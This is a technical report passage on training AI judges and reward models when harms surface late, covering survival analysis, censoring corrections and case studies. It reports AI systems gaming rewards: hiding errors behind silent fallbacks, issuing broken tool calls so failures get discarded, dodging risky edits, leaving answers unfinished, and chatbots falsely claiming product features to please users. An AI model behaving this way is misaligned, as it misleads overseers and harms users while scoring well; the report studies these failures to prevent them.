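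The more serious problem for an AI judge is probably that old records describe older policies, users and tasks. In advertising, Yasui and colleagues estimate that labelling about 90 percent of samples correctly requires waiting at least two weeks, and they cite a dataset in which 11.3 percent of traffic came from new campaigns. A model trained only on old clicks would have no data from those campaigns. In software, Sahar and colleagues cite a study of OpenStack and Qt which found that defect predictors typically lose power after one year. If the target horizon is one year, a judge's newest training example is already a year old at the training cutoff.

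Coding agents may change faster than those projects did. Rahman and colleagues' data showed that a newer tool can have almost no records with even eight months of follow-up. A judge trained on the remaining records might learn to spot older agents' mistakes but miss those of current agents. This error can make the judge too lenient or too strict, and its size is hard to predict. The fake-negative bias, by contrast, has a known direction, and developers can calculate its size if they know the delay distribution.

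Shortening the target horizon lets developers train on more recent data, but it changes what the judge predicts. With a 60-day horizon, every record at least 60 days old has a final label, and the judge correctly learns that A causes harm within 60 days in 5.4 percent of cases and B in 14.3 percent. It again ranks A above B, this time because the developers chose a target that excludes most of A's harms, which occur after day 60.

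### More data, and record age as an input

Collecting more records of the same age makes the estimate more precise but does not correct its error. With 1,000 records of action A at age 60 days, the observed harm rate would be about 5.4 percent, give or take 1.4 percentage points. With a million records, it would still be about 5.4 percent, give or take 0.04 points. Yasui and colleagues note more generally that a model trained on such labels usually does not converge on the right answer, even as the sample grows without limit.

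A more capable model can't fix this, because no model can tell a rare event from a slow one using early labels alone. Suppose a third action causes harm with probability 0.10, after a mean delay of 77 days. At day 60 its observed harm rate is 5.4 percent, the same as A's. At day 30 the rates are 3.2 percent for this action and 2.9 percent for A, a gap smaller than the sampling error with 1,000 records of each. By day 365 the rates are 9.9 percent for this action and 21.1 percent for A.

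Developers could also give the judge the age of each record as an input. It would then learn a separate event probability for each age, p(x) · F(a | x), instead of one average over all ages. This helps only if they set the age to the target horizon when scoring a new action. If they entered the action's actual age, zero, the judge would predict almost no harm from anything. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising model that can give predictions for any horizon up to the target window.

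The judge also needs training records that have reached the target horizon. If its oldest records are 60 days old, a prediction for day 365 is an extrapolation, and A and the third action look the same in the data. Any older records come from older agents. With a single training cutoff, a record's age determines its date, so the judge cannot separate harm that appears because more time has passed from harm that occurred because earlier agents were worse. A prediction for day 365 then amounts to a prediction of how the action would have turned out if an agent had taken it a year ago. Developers can separate the two explanations by comparing actions from different months at the same age, which requires knowing when each event arrived.

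## Training an AI against a judge that has seen only early outcomes

Consulting a judge more often to predict outcomes doesn't change its error on a given action, but using its scores as the reward for training a policy increases its average error, because the policy learns to take overrated actions more often. Training can also make harms surface later or push bad cases into records that developers discard, so a correction based on the earlier policy's records stops working.

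### How a fixed error grows

In each cycle of trial-and-error training, the policy proposes several actions for the same goal, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes actions that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. The judge trained on 60-day-old records assigns a 5.4 percent probability of harm to action A and 14.3 percent to action B, but the true probabilities are 30 and 15 percent. A therefore scores above average in every cycle, and its probability rises until the policy takes almost no other action.

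If the policy starts with an even mix of A and B, the judge's average estimate of harm is 9.8 percent and the true average is 22.5 percent. Once the policy takes only A, the estimate is 5.4 percent and the true figure is 30 percent. The developers see estimated harm fall by almost half, while true harm has risen by a third. The judge underestimates A's harm by 24.6 percentage points and B's by 0.7 throughout, but the policy now takes only A, where the error is larger.

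Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the form that Liang and colleagues describe, training maximises

E[r(x) − β log(π(x) / π₀(x))],

where r is the judge's score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective takes each action with probability proportional to π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β). The table uses the judge's estimated harm, with a minus sign, as the score.

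| Penalty strength β | Share of A | Judge's estimate of harm | True harm | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 9.8% | 22.5% | 12.7 |
| 0.10 | 71% | 8.0% | 25.6% | 17.6 |
| 0.05 | 85% | 6.7% | 27.8% | 21.1 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 5.5% | 29.8% | 24.3 |
| No penalty | 100% | 5.4% | 30.0% | 24.6 |

A stronger penalty limits the damage, but every row after the first is worse for users than no training at all.

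None of this requires the policy to intend to deceive, or to have information about the judge's window or when harms appear. In the invoice example, an agent that skips the test for a second currency gets the same early outcome as a careful agent and finishes sooner. If the judge gives any credit for speed, training will favour skipping the test.

Picking the best of several attempts has a similar effect, but it can choose only among actions the policy already proposes. If half of all attempts are A, the best of eight will be A more than 99 percent of the time. If 1 percent are A, the best of eight will be A only about 8 percent of the time, whereas training could eventually raise A's share to nearly 100 percent. So a judge that seems harmless when developers use it to rank attempts may do much more damage when they use it as a reward.

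A mental-health chatbot called Ash provides some evidence for this difference. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict users' later behaviour and used a weighted sum of its predictions as a score. Picking the highest-scoring reply improved predicted retention (the chance that the user comes back). When they trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning on the same score, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words with little useful content added. Users' agreement and insight fell, although the score rewarded both. These results come from simulated users and one training run, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

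Optimising harder against a reward tends to produce more of whatever the reward overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots trained to attract "Love" reactions from users. Messages that ended a chat affectionately had often received these reactions, so the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2.0 percent in a moderately optimised model and 2.8 percent in an aggressively optimised one. Only the aggressively optimised model repeated the word in an obviously unnatural way. The error grew with optimisation, as the bias towards A does in the table, although it was unrelated to late outcomes.

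Retraining the judge on the new policy's records won't quickly correct the error, because those records are too recent. A month after the policy switches to A, the new records are at most 30 days old, and only about 1.5 percent of them show harm. A judge retrained on these records alone would rate A even more favourably than before.

The same difficulty appears in the theory of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and sees the reward only for the one it chose. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) shows that if the delay depends on the reward, the best action can have a lower average observed reward than an inferior one while much of the feedback is missing. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, studies a harder version in which a report doesn't reveal which round it came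 from. The guarantee for Han's algorithm depends on how long it takes for the missing share of an inferior action's reports to fall below the gap between its average reward and the best action's. If the missing share can be as large as that gap, the missing reports could account for the whole difference between the actions, and any method's worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

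### Three ways to score well without doing better

The judge's estimate is the product p(x) · F(a | x) derived earlier. Training can lower it by making harm less likely (a smaller p), which is what developers want. Training can also lower it by shrinking F, either by moving the policy to actions whose harms arrive later or by changing how the policy carries out an action. If developers discard some records, a policy can also improve its average by getting its worst cases discarded.

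Choosing actions whose harms appear late is the easiest of these problems to correct, because the delay distribution for A is the same however often the policy takes A. If developers know from older records that 18.1 percent of A's harms and 95.0 percent of B's appear within 60 days, they can divide the observed rates by those shares. This gives the true harm rates of 30 percent for A and 15 percent for B, and training against a judge fitted to the corrected figures will move the policy towards B.

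That correction fails once the policy changes the delay. Suppose the agent learns to add a fallback to its code, so that the program silently uses an old exchange rate when the current one is missing, instead of stopping. Customers suffer the same harm but take longer to notice it, and A's mean delay grows from 300 to 900 days. At day 60, only 6.4 percent of the harms have appeared, and the observed harm rate is 1.9 percent. Dividing by the old share of 18.1 percent gives 10.7 percent, so the corrected judge again ranks A above B, even though A still causes harm 30 percent of the time. The earlier policy's records can't reveal the mistake, because that policy didn't write such fallbacks.

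Adding fallbacks that hide errors increases the reward most directly when the reward comes from the new policy's own early outcomes, or from a judge that developers keep retraining on those outcomes. A frozen judge rewards fallbacks only if code with similar features had few early complaints in the old records. That seems likely enough to worry about, since hiding an error usually reduces complaints in the short run.

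In a related case from the study of Ash, Zhu and colleagues selected replies to increase users' agreement and reduce their disagreement. The frequency of signs of distress in users' messages fell by 1.8 percentage points, but users also wrote 2.85 fewer words per message. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users were disclosing less, not feeling better. A judge trained on distress in users' messages would have scored the policy as an improvement. Some of the undisclosed distress might be recorded later, but some might never be, and no model of delay can recover that part.

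Discarding records creates a different incentive. Suppose an agent receives 40 hard tasks, of which 60 percent end in harm, and 60 easy tasks, of which 10 percent do. The overall harm rate is 30 percent. Before training, one record in ten dropped out regardless of difficulty. After training, three-quarters of the hard tasks drop out, but still only one in ten of the easy ones. The harm rate among the remaining records is about 18 percent, although users are no better off.

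One standard correction gives each remaining record extra weight to stand in for similar records that dropped out. If developers take the weights from the earlier policy's data, every record gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 18 percent. Recalculating the weights on the new policy's data would correct the estimate to 30 percent if the data show which tasks were hard and the hard tasks still in the data resemble the missing ones. The second condition may not hold if the policy can recognise the tasks it is about to fail.

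### A controlled test with unfinished answers

The clearest experimental evidence on discarded records comes from mathematics, where the limit is on an answer's length instead of its age. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training language models to solve problems through long chains of written reasoning. The first stage of training cut off responses at about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). When one model's training began, this limit left about 40 percent of its responses unfinished. An unfinished response resembles a censored record because nobody knows whether its answer would have been right.

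The report expresses the measured accuracy on a problem as

(share of responses that finish) × (accuracy of the responses that finish).

Training can raise either factor, just as training against an early-outcome judge can lower either p or F. The researchers compared counting unfinished responses as wrong with leaving them out of training. When they left out unfinished responses, accuracy among finished responses rose, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen steady progress. But the unfinished share also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. The report says this is apparently "a form of reward hacking", which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

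Counting unfinished responses as wrong avoided this, but it also changed when responses finished. During the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because the model finished more responses within the limit, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. The change did no lasting harm in this case. When later allowed 32,000 tokens, a model trained with the shorter limit was about as accurate as the original model, and its responses were less than half as long on average.

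The direction of the training pressure depends on how missing outcomes are counted. In the mathematics experiment, an unfinished response counted as a failure, so training produced earlier answers. If developers count a software change without a defect report as a success, training would instead favour changes whose defects are reported later. A token limit is also much simpler than months of software use. The model directly controlled the length of its answer, but an agent has less control over when a customer notices a bug, so the effect would probably be weaker or slower to develop in software.

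### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, trains its coding model Composer on real users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version if the results are good. Users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit.

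In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, this training raised the rate at which Composer 1.5's edits persisted in the code by 2.28 percent. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent and response time by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say how long an edit must last to count as persisting. In a separate post, *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define Cursor's "Keep Rate" as the share of an agent's changes still in the user's code after fixed intervals. They treat edits that users had to redo as a sign of poor quality. Keep Rate is a reasonable measure of early dissatisfaction, but the faulty invoice export would have had a perfect Keep Rate until day 140.

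Composer's training also produced two cases of reward hacking. In one, the model exploited how Cursor handled invalid tool calls, the structured commands (such as "read this file") that Composer issues to act on a user's files. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer then learned to issue a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail. This is the same incentive as in the hard-task example, observed in a commercial product. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

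In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward did not penalise further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing.

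*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the opposite bias in a chat product. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and gave their thumbs-up to the final answer instead, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team used these predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies, not directly as a reward for reinforcement learning. Whether clarifying questions become too common or too rare seems to depend on which step of the conversation receives the label.

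Jackson and colleagues give three serious arguments for fast loops. First, training with real users avoids the errors that come from simulating them, and they consider users the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate. Second, a short cycle means that nearly all the training data come from the current model, and they argue that older data would increase the risk of training a behaviour past the point where it helps. Third, they argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when people are trying to get work done, because each hack works like a bug report that the company can use to improve the training.

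The first two arguments are convincing for outcomes that arrive quickly. They also identify a real drawback of waiting, which is that mature records come from older agents. The third argument depends on how soon the damage becomes visible. Cursor could see broken tool calls and missing edits within hours or days, but a defect that appears later wouldn't produce a bug report in time. At one new version every five hours, the company could release 672 versions in the 140 days before the customer complained about the invoices, and each could have been trained on records that counted similar changes as successes.

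Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Whether the reward does capture this is in dispute when harms appear late. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will return only every few hours and judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help with problems visible on the day of delivery, but a few hours is still far shorter than the delays measured for software defects.

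### What happens when feedback comes after the outcome

Cursor has not published a comparison of early and late feedback, but Liang and colleagues ran one with simulated shoppers. Each shopper wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three options. Only the chatbot could see every product's features. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, chose a product and compared pairs of conversations to provide the training feedback.

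Liang and colleagues measured the true result with a utility score. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. A shopper who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

When the simulated shopper gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In the "partial hindsight" version, the shopper learned whether the purchase met the requirement before giving feedback. The results for Llama-2-7B are below, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO is an online method that trains against a reward model, while DPO trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

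| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Feedback after the outcome lowered satisfaction but made true utility positive. With immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO, and the difference was statistically significant. One possible explanation is that PPO keeps generating and scoring new answers during training, so it exploits a flawed reward more fully, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

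The pattern also appeared in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice. Some of the damage carried over to other tasks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a question-answering test for invented facts fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after training on immediate feedback from shopping conversations, but was 0.58 after training on hindsight feedback.

The human study described earlier, in which shoppers rated the chatbots again after learning the outcome, also measured true utility, and it measured regret by letting participants keep or return what they had bought. It had 200 participants and used Llama-3-8B chatbots trained with DPO. Average true utility was −0.16 with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the hindsight chatbot but not for the other, so they were much less useful for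 judging whether the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had helped.

These results are good evidence that training on early approval can make outcomes worse, but weaker evidence of how well simulated hindsight would work for delayed outcomes in practice. The chatbots were small and old by current standards, and the outcomes were easy to simulate because a product either had the feature or did not. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model to simulate outcomes under PPO, true utility was still positive, at 0.12. They argue that simulation errors do less damage because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot cannot gain by distorting it. But a simulator with no examples of a currency bug surfacing after 140 days would probably not produce one.

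Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much hindsight is enough. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the difference in value between two policies can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. The error shrinks towards zero as N grows, but it can shrink slowly. With daily steps and γ = 0.999, consequences after day 60 can still account for 94 percent of the largest possible difference. After a full year the figure is 69 percent. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about a short window unless late consequences hardly matter or rarely differ between policies.

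The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a less controlled example from a large deployed system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, the company tested the update on a small number of users and looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results looked good, partly because some of these tests used the same kind of immediate feedback as the new reward.

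OpenAI wrote in its first statement that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That supports the concern about short-term feedback, but the evidence about delay is weak because the company saw the problem within about two days of completing the release. It also has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

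### Training a judge on replayed outcomes

Strategy games let researchers test a judge on late outcomes without waiting months. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, used Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build cities and develop technology over many turns. The game shows a running score, but a player who invests in growth may score low early and high at the end. Liu and colleagues call a pair of positions a "scoreboard trap" if the position with the higher current score leads to the worse final result. Traps made up 26 percent of the Freeciv pairs under the game's default rules, and between 8 and 68 percent of pairs across eight games.

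Each position's final result was the average final score after the game's built-in computer players finished it eight times from a saved copy. The comparison included only pairs whose averages differed clearly. Six language models, asked which of two positions would do better, chose correctly in 77 to 82 percent of ordinary pairs but in only 26 to 34 percent of trap pairs, where random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Warning the models that the visible score could mislead raised accuracy on trap pairs to between 32 and 38 percent for the five largest. The models relied too much on what looked good at the time, much like a judge trained on early outcomes.

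Liu and colleagues then tested whether the source of the labels mattered by training two copies of a seven-billion-parameter judge on the same 3,592 pairs. One copy learned from the replayed outcomes and the other from the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers matched the replayed outcome on 67.8 percent of all the training pairs but only 48.9 percent of the trap pairs.

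On new trap pairs, the judge trained on replayed outcomes was right 61.0 percent of the time, and the judge trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's answers was right 39.1 percent of the time. The judge trained on outcomes also did better on ordinary pairs, 85.9 percent to 76.3 percent. Since the two copies differed only in their training labels, this is good evidence that a judge can pick up an early-outcome bias from the model that labels its data. However, each copy was trained only once, and the margins of error on the trap pairs just touched. A judge trained on 10,800 pairs with outcome labels reached 77.5 percent on trap pairs.

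A better judge didn't always produce a better player. Liu and colleagues trained one player on the judge's scores and compared it with players trained on the running score or only on the final score. When training started with 80 turns left, where traps are common, training on the judge's scores raised the final score by 8.94 points, compared with 5.04 for training on the final score and 0.83 for training on the running score. Over the full 120 turns, the player trained on the judge alone ended with 21.3 points, while the other two had about 23. The judge's scores barely distinguished between positions early in the game. Between turns 10 and 29, their rank correlation with the final result was only about 0.1, compared with about 0.35 for the running score. Using the final score as the reward early in the game and the judge's score later gave 23.35 points, about the same as the simpler methods.

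The judge also needed updating as the player improved. It could only compare two positions, so Liu and colleagues computed a reward by having it compare each position with a small set of reference positions whose final results they knew. Comparisons with a fixed set stopped distinguishing good play from better play, so after every four training updates they proposed a new set built from 40 recent games. They accepted it only if the resulting scores tracked the final results of the next 40 games. They could run this check because a game's final result is known as soon as it ends. For a coding agent whose defects take 140 days to appear, the same check would cover only versions the developers had replaced months earlier.

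## Survival analysis for incomplete outcome records

If no harm has come to light 60 days after a code change was merged, developers still don't know whether the change will cause harm within a year. Survival analysis lets them train a judge on the fact that no harm was found in those 60 days, without labeling the change safe or discarding the record. The calculations are fairly simple, but they depend on assumptions about why records are incomplete, and developers can't test the most important one using the records themselves.

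### The censored likelihood

A standard way to fit a model is to choose the settings that make the observed data as probable as possible. In survival analysis, a record whose event arrived at age t contributes f(t | x), the probability that the event arrives at exactly that age, where x stands for the goal and the action. A record that still has no event at age t contributes S(t | x), the probability of no event so far. With δ = 1 for records with an event and δ = 0 for censored ones, training maximises the sum over all records of

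δ log f(t | x) + (1 − δ) log S(t | x).

With a cutoff on day 30, the change that caused the invoice bug contributes log S(30 | x). A judge can make this term large by predicting either that such changes rarely cause defects or that their defects take more than 30 days to appear. If the change had been labeled "no defect", only the first prediction would have fit. With a cutoff on day 200, the same change contributes log f(140 | x).

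*Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (2019) derives this formula by assuming that the time observation stops is independent of the time the event would occur.

### A judge that outputs hazards

*A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks* (Gensheimer and Narasimhan, 2018) describes a version of survival analysis that suits neural networks well. It divides the follow-up time into intervals, and the network outputs a hazard for each one, the probability that the event happens in that interval if it hasn't happened earlier. To build a judge this way, developers can take a language model that reads the goal and the action and add an output layer with one number per interval, converted to a probability.

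If the event arrives in interval j, the record's loss is

−log hⱼ − Σ log(1 − hᵢ), summed over the intervals i before j.

If observation stops after interval j without an event, the loss is

−Σ log(1 − hᵢ), summed over the intervals up to and including j.

This is the yes/no log loss from the start of the report, applied once to each interval in which the record was under observation. For the invoice change, each label records whether a defect report arrived in that interval.

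| Interval | Cutoff on day 30 | Cutoff on day 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 30 | No | No |
| Days 30 to 60 | Not used | No |
| Days 60 to 120 | Not used | No |
| Days 120 to 180 | Not used | Yes |
| Days 180 to 365 | Not used | Not used |

*Survival stacking* (2021) turns survival analysis into ordinary classification in much the same way, but its loss has a term for each observed event instead of each fixed interval.

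To get the probability of an event by the target horizon, developers multiply the chances of getting through each interval and subtract the result from 1:

P(event by horizon | x) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_B),

where B is the number of intervals up to the horizon. If the judge outputs hazards of 2, 2, 4, 5 and 8 percent for the five intervals above, the probability of no defect report in a year is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.92 ≈ 0.81, so the probability of a report is 19 percent.

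Gensheimer and Narasimhan mostly used 15 to 40 intervals, with wider ones at later ages so that each contained a similar number of events. If observation stops partway through an interval, the record counts as surviving that interval only if at least half of it had passed. Never counting these partial intervals would make the estimated survival too low. Each record's loss depends only on that record, so developers can train in small batches, as they normally do with language models.

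*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a simple model of this kind to AI agents, measuring time in steps instead of days. The event was the agent's first decision to make a claim, which ended its run. Agents that never made a claim were censored at step 20. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with one row for each step an agent took. Only the step limit caused censoring, so they avoided the problem of users who leave.

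### What language models add

Gögl and Yau (2026), in *Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models*, attached a hazard layer to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on data from 8,902 cancer cases, including pathology reports and gene activity, and also taught it to state a three-year survival probability in words. The hazard layer had a concordance (the share of comparable pairs put in the right order) of 0.765, compared with 0.626 for the stated probabilities.

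Part of that gap comes from the inputs rather than the output layer, because the stated probabilities were based only on the text. When the hazard layer also had only the text, it scored 0.673, compared with 0.637 for the stated probabilities. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.746 by answering questions about each patient's chances, with no training on this cohort's outcomes. So the hazard layer seems better than asking a small model for a number, but using a larger model may help more than adding a special output layer.

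In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to predict cancer patients' survival from written descriptions, without training it on the task. They compared it with random survival forests, a standard machine-learning method, trained on each dataset. The language model had lower concordance for all five cancers in both datasets. For prostate cancer in one dataset, its concordance was 0.75 against 0.82, although its average error was smaller, at 5.52 years against 6.58. It also underestimated survival by more at longer horizons.

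This is discouraging for anyone hoping to do without outcome records, because judges are mainly used to rank actions. Gögl and Yau suggest that untrained language models mostly recall published survival statistics. There are far fewer published figures on how long agents' mistakes stay hidden than on cancer survival, so an untrained judge would probably do worse on software than these models did on patients.

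### Kaplan-Meier and inverse weighting on 100 records

This example shows how the standard estimates use incomplete records. Suppose 100 records describe actions that are alike in every relevant way, and the target horizon is 180 days. Fifty records are 60 days old, and the other fifty are at least 180 days old. Each group has 6 harms by day 60, and the older group has 6 more by day 180.

The older group is complete, and 12 of its 50 actions caused harm, so the true rate is 0.24. Counting the unresolved records as safe gives 18 harms in 100 records, or 0.18. Dropping the 44 unresolved records leaves 18 harms in 56 records, or 0.32.

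The Kaplan-Meier estimate takes the share of records still under observation that have no event in each successive period, then multiplies these shares together. In the first 60 days, developers observe all 100 records and see 12 harms, so the share without harm is 88/100 = 0.88. The 44 unresolved younger records then drop out of the calculation. Of the 44 older records that remain, 6 have a harm by day 180, so the share without harm is 38/44 ≈ 0.864. The probability of no harm in either period is 0.88 × 0.864 = 0.76, which gives a harm rate of 0.24.

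With no inputs, the hazard judge reduces to the Kaplan-Meier estimator. Its loss is then lowest when each interval's hazard equals the number of events in that interval divided by the number of records at risk, meaning those still under observation without an event.

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting (IPCW) gives the same answer by giving extra weight to fully observed records to make up for the censored ones. Every record covers the first 60 days, so the 12 early harms each get a weight of 1. Developers can observe only 44 of the 88 remaining records after day 60. The probability of remaining under observation is therefore 0.5, and each of these 44 records gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The 6 late harms count as 12, and the 38 safe records count as 76. The weighted harm rate is (12 + 12) / (12 + 12 + 76) = 0.24.

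| Method | Calculation | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count unresolved records as safe | 18 / 100 | 0.18 |
| Drop unresolved records | 18 / 56 | 0.32 |
| Kaplan-Meier | 1 − (88/100 × 38/44) | 0.24 |
| IPCW | (12 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 100 | 0.24 |

The 50 older records alone also give an estimate of 0.24. Adding the younger records reduces the standard error only modestly, from 6.0 to about 5.3 percentage points, because they contain no information about days 60 to 180.

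Survival analysis helps more when the agent has changed. Suppose the younger records come from a new version of the agent, and only 3 of its 50 changes caused harm within 60 days. Developers can combine this early record with the older version's later one, which gives an estimated harm rate of 1 − (47/50 × 38/44) ≈ 0.19. This is an informed guess because it assumes that changes that cause no harm in their first 60 days are as likely to cause harm later under the new version as under the old one. But it uses the available evidence on the current agent, which would be left out if the judge were trained only on old records.

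IPCW is easy to add to an existing judge because it needs no new output layer. Developers keep the ordinary log loss on the outcome at the horizon, leave out records whose outcome is unknown by then, and multiply each remaining record's loss by its weight. Gaikwad compared the approaches on simulated data in which bad labels arrived at a different speed from good ones. With 6,400 examples, discarding the missing labels and counting them as negative both still had an excess error of about 0.025, while the excess error with IPCW went to zero as the data grew.

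A method that also used the unlabelled examples beat inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW) at every sample size, but it was given the true delay parameters, which no developer has. On real advertising logs from Criteo, a model that ignored the delay scored about 2 AUC points lower at short windows than one trained on the eventual labels. IPCW closed only part of that gap.

### Cox regression and learning from pairs

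Cox regression is the most familiar survival model with inputs. It assumes that every record has the same underlying hazard curve, h₀(t), multiplied by a factor that depends on the inputs:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · e^(g(x)),

where g(x) is the score that the judge learns. The method never has to estimate h₀ while it learns the scores. Each time an event arrives, it compares the record that had the event with all the records that could have had it. Suppose 44 changes are at risk when a defect report arrives, 22 of them touch currency code, and the current scores double the hazard for those 22. Each currency change then has a probability of 2/(22 × 2 + 22 × 1), or 3.0 percent, of being the one responsible, and each of the others has 1.5 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the changes that actually failed more probable. Developers then have to estimate h₀ separately to get a probability at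 the horizon.

Gensheimer and Narasimhan object that each comparison in a Cox model involves every record with longer follow-up, so the calculation doesn't work when training uses small batches. This may matter less in practice, since Gögl and Yau's language model reached a concordance of 0.773 with a Cox output and 0.765 with a hazard output.

The assumption of a constant multiplier is a bigger problem for judges. Action A from the earlier examples causes harm often but late, and action B causes it less often but early, so the ratio of their hazards changes over time. In the earlier log, with 25 mature and 75 sixty-day-old records of each action, Cox regression would estimate A's hazard at about 0.6 times B's and wrongly rank A as safer. A judge that estimates a separate hazard for each interval can recover the correct probabilities of harm by day 365, 21.1 percent for A and 15.0 percent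 for B.

The same weakness affects a recent method for training language models on censored records. In *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion parameters to predict which of two patients would have an event first. Suppose one patient has the event at 5 years, another has it at 10, and observation of a third stops at 8. The first patient can be paired with either of the others, but the second and third can't be paired because nobody knows whether the third had the event between years 8 and 10. In one of the two datasets, 95.7 percent of the sampled pairs included a censored patient, so the method uses many records that a yes/no label at a fixed horizon would exclude.

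Wei and colleagues score a new patient by comparing them with 50 reference patients and counting how often the model predicts that the new patient will have the event first. Concordance for deaths in intensive care was 0.776, compared with 0.753 for Cox regression. For bone fractures it was 0.742, compared with 0.737, a difference well within the margin of error.

The resulting score has no fixed meaning as a probability, so developers couldn't use it to block changes with more than a 10 percent chance of a defect. Comparing which event comes first also favors options whose harm appears later. In the log above, the B record's harm comes first in about 71 percent of comparable pairs of A and B records, so a judge trained on those pairs would prefer A. Even if every record had reached day 365, A's harm would come first in only 55 percent of pairs, although A is 1.4 times as likely as B to have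 caused harm.

In *From Hazard Functions to Language Space* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026), a language model learned to reproduce a Cox model's risk predictions, and it ranked patients competitively in three medical datasets. A judge trained this way would also learn any errors the Cox model made about harms that are slow to appear.

### When something else ends the wait

Deleting code is a competing event, because a deleted change can no longer produce a defect report. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes and the team deletes 40 of them before day 60, none with a reported defect. Twelve of the other 60 produce a defect report between day 60 and day 180. If developers treat deletion as ordinary censoring, Kaplan-Meier gives a harm rate of 12/60, or 20 percent, but only 12 percent of all the changes caused harm.

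The error can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent's code is never deleted and 15 of its 100 changes cause harm. It looks better than the first agent because its rate is 15 percent and the first agent's is 20 percent, but it harms more users.

Censoring the 40 deleted changes treats them as if they had stayed in the code and failed at the same rate as the rest. The 20 percent would be the harm rate without deletions only if the deleted changes were as faulty as the ones the team kept. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains that treating a competing event as censoring gives valid hazards but doesn't justify interpreting the result as what would happen without that event.

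For the share of all actions that end in harm, developers need the cumulative incidence, which is the probability that the event arrives by a given age when competing events can happen first. A hazard judge can provide it by predicting two probabilities for each interval i, one of a defect report (dᵢ) and one of deletion (rᵢ), with "neither" taking up the rest. The probability of a defect report by the horizon is the sum over all intervals j of

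dⱼ × the product of (1 − dᵢ − rᵢ) over the intervals i before j.

In the example, all the deletions come before day 60 and all the defects after it, so the result is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

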